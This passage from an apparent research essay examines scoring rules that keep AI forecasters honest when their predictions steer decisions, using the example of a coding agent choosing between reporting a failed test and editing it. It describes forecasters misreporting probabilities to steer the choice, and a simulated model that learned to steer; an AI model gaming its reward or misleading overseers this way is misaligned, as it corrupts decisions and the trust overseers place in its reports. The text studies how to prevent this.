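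*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm of how a forecaster can exploit this. In the coding case, suppose a forecaster believes that a report has a 50% chance of going well and an edit has a 25% chance. The team will take whichever action gets the higher forecast. The forecaster's reward is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. For a single event with no choice involved, the forecaster gets the highest expected score by giving its true belief.

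If the forecaster is honest, the team reports the failure, and the expected score is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. If the forecaster instead claims that a report has only a 20% chance, the team edits the test. The forecaster's honest 25% for the edit then has an expected score of

0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 ≈ −0.56.

The forecaster benefits from lying because the edit's result is easier to predict and nobody checks the 20%. It isn't rewarded for bad edits as such, but the team still takes the worse action.

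### Making every forecast count

The standard remedy is to choose at random, giving every action some chance, and to divide the score by the probability of the action taken. This is inverse-propensity weighting applied to the forecaster's pay. Let φⱼ be the probability that the team takes action j, and sⱼ the forecaster's expected score if it does. The forecaster then expects

Σⱼ φⱼ × (sⱼ / φⱼ) = Σⱼ sⱼ.

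The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster can't gain by steering the choice. In the example, honesty about both actions gives an expected total score of −0.69 − 0.56 ≈ −1.26 (summed before rounding). The false 20% claim has an expected score of 0.5 × ln 0.2 + 0.5 × ln 0.8 ≈ −0.92, which lowers the total to about −1.48.

Each action's probability of being chosen has to be above zero. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) gives a general formula for the scores that make honesty optimal under a given rule for choosing. The formula allows almost any score for an action with zero probability, because that score doesn't affect the forecaster's expected score.

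To keep forecasters honest in this way, the team must sometimes take an action that it expects to be worse. It can do this rarely, but the scores grow as the action becomes rarer. If the team edits only 1% of the time, it multiplies the score for an edit by 100. A forecaster who honestly gave the edit a 25% chance of going well would score about −139 if it did. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows that traders can limit their losses to what they paid if they buy securities instead of receiving scores. But this moves the risk to whoever runs the market, whose possible losses then have no fixed limit.

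As with exploration, some actions are too harmful to take at random. For example, a company would not let a coding agent delete a customer database in one run in a thousand just to give a forecaster a reason to report its predictions honestly.

Several methods avoid the randomness. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, also considers asking for a recommendation instead of forecasts. An expert who gets a share of the benefit has a reason to recommend the best action, but the team must then be able to put a value on every outcome.

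An overseer can also score forecasts against something other than the result. In Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, the decision-maker has its own rough signal about how an action would turn out. The experts forecast that signal, and the decision-maker scores them on it whichever action it takes. An overseer could use a private review of the bug as the signal. The method requires the overseer's signal to be independent of the experts' signals once the true outcome is fixed, and equally reliable. If the overseer has no signal, it can get one from an adviser who shares in the profits, or from two experts whom it rewards for agreeing, with a correction for agreement that carries no information. These people must not collude with the forecasters.

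### Forecasters who compete

Hudson's joint scoring rules let the team always take the action it prefers, with no private signal and no randomness. Two or more forecasters predict the results of every action. The team judges each action by its most favourable forecast and takes the one that looks best. Each forecaster's final score is the score of its forecast for that action minus the average score of the others' forecasts, so the final scores add up to zero.

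A forecaster now gains nothing from steering the team towards a predictable action, because its rivals can predict that action more easily too. Suppose both forecasters give a report a 20% chance, so that the team edits. Both score zero, but either could do better by giving the honest 50%. The team would then report the failure, and the honest forecaster's expected score would be −0.69 + 0.92 ≈ 0.22. Exaggerating an action's chance also lowers a forecaster's expected score. If one forecaster gives the edit a 90% chance and the other gives the honest 25%, the team edits, and the first forecaster's expected score is about −1.19.

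Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the team takes the action it would prefer if it knew the true probabilities, and the forecasts for that action are honest. Among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only those whose scores sum to a constant can achieve this.

The proof assumes that all the forecasters have the same information, the opposite of Babichenko's assumption, so it doesn't cover a contest between an overseer and an agent who know different things. Two copies of one model come closer to having the same information, though they may also make the same mistakes.

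The guarantee is also weaker for the actions the team doesn't take. Forecasters have no reason to lie about these actions, but they aren't penalised for small errors. A large error is risky, because a rival may be able to get the team to take that action and profit from the mistake. So the method can show that reporting was better than editing without giving an accurate figure for how much better. If the team wants accurate forecasts for the alternatives, it can randomise, but only among actions it would be willing to take at random if it knew their true prospects, so it never has to risk the database.

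Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Ordinary training made the forecasting model more accurate about whichever action was chosen, because the model learned to steer the choice. Its accuracy across all actions improved early on but then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competitive scores, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results both kept rising. Competitive scores also removed most of the steering from a model that had already learned to steer.

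### Asking for a second opinion

Even honest forecasts can mislead the team if they leave out a distinction that matters. In Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, a company chooses between keeping its old software and deploying a new version:

| Outcome | Value | Chance with old software | Chance with new software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds the target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
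| Meets the target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

If the forecaster lists all four outcomes separately, the old software is worth 7.6 and the new version 7.45. If the forecaster combines the two kinds of failure, and the company values a failure at 2.5, the old software is worth 7.1 and the new version about 7.8. The company would then deploy the new version, even though every probability it received was correct.

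Hudson and colleagues prove that no score for a single forecaster can always prevent this. They solve the problem by letting a second forecaster divide the outcomes more finely. If the extra detail changes the decision, the second forecaster gains and the first loses. The first forecaster then does best to give the simplest list of outcomes for which no further detail could change the decision. When the forecasters also have to supply the probabilities, the proof again assumes that they have the same beliefs.

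In a test of the idea on code, Claude Opus 5 saw two solutions to a programming problem and proposed unit tests, and Claude Sonnet 5 had to choose the better solution from the tests alone. A plain request produced nearly 14 tests on average. Strong demands for brevity cut this to just under 2, but made the tests less useful. When the prompt described the second-opinion game, Opus proposed fewer tests than it did with ordinary prompts that produced about equally useful tests, and Sonnet chose more accurately. No rival model looked for omissions in this experiment, so it shows only that describing the game helps.

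All these methods depend on preventing forecasters from influencing their own scores. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, argues that advice should influence the decision, but that advisers should not determine the result used to grade them. Let ε measure how far an adviser's own report can shift the probabilities of the grade it receives, and L how strongly its pay depends on that grade. The adviser's incentive to be honest then shrinks by up to 2Lε. An overseer who says that the agent should have reported the failure, and then estimates what the report would have been worth, fully determines the result used to grade that advice. The company could reduce this influence by having someone who hasn't seen the overseer's advice make the estimate.
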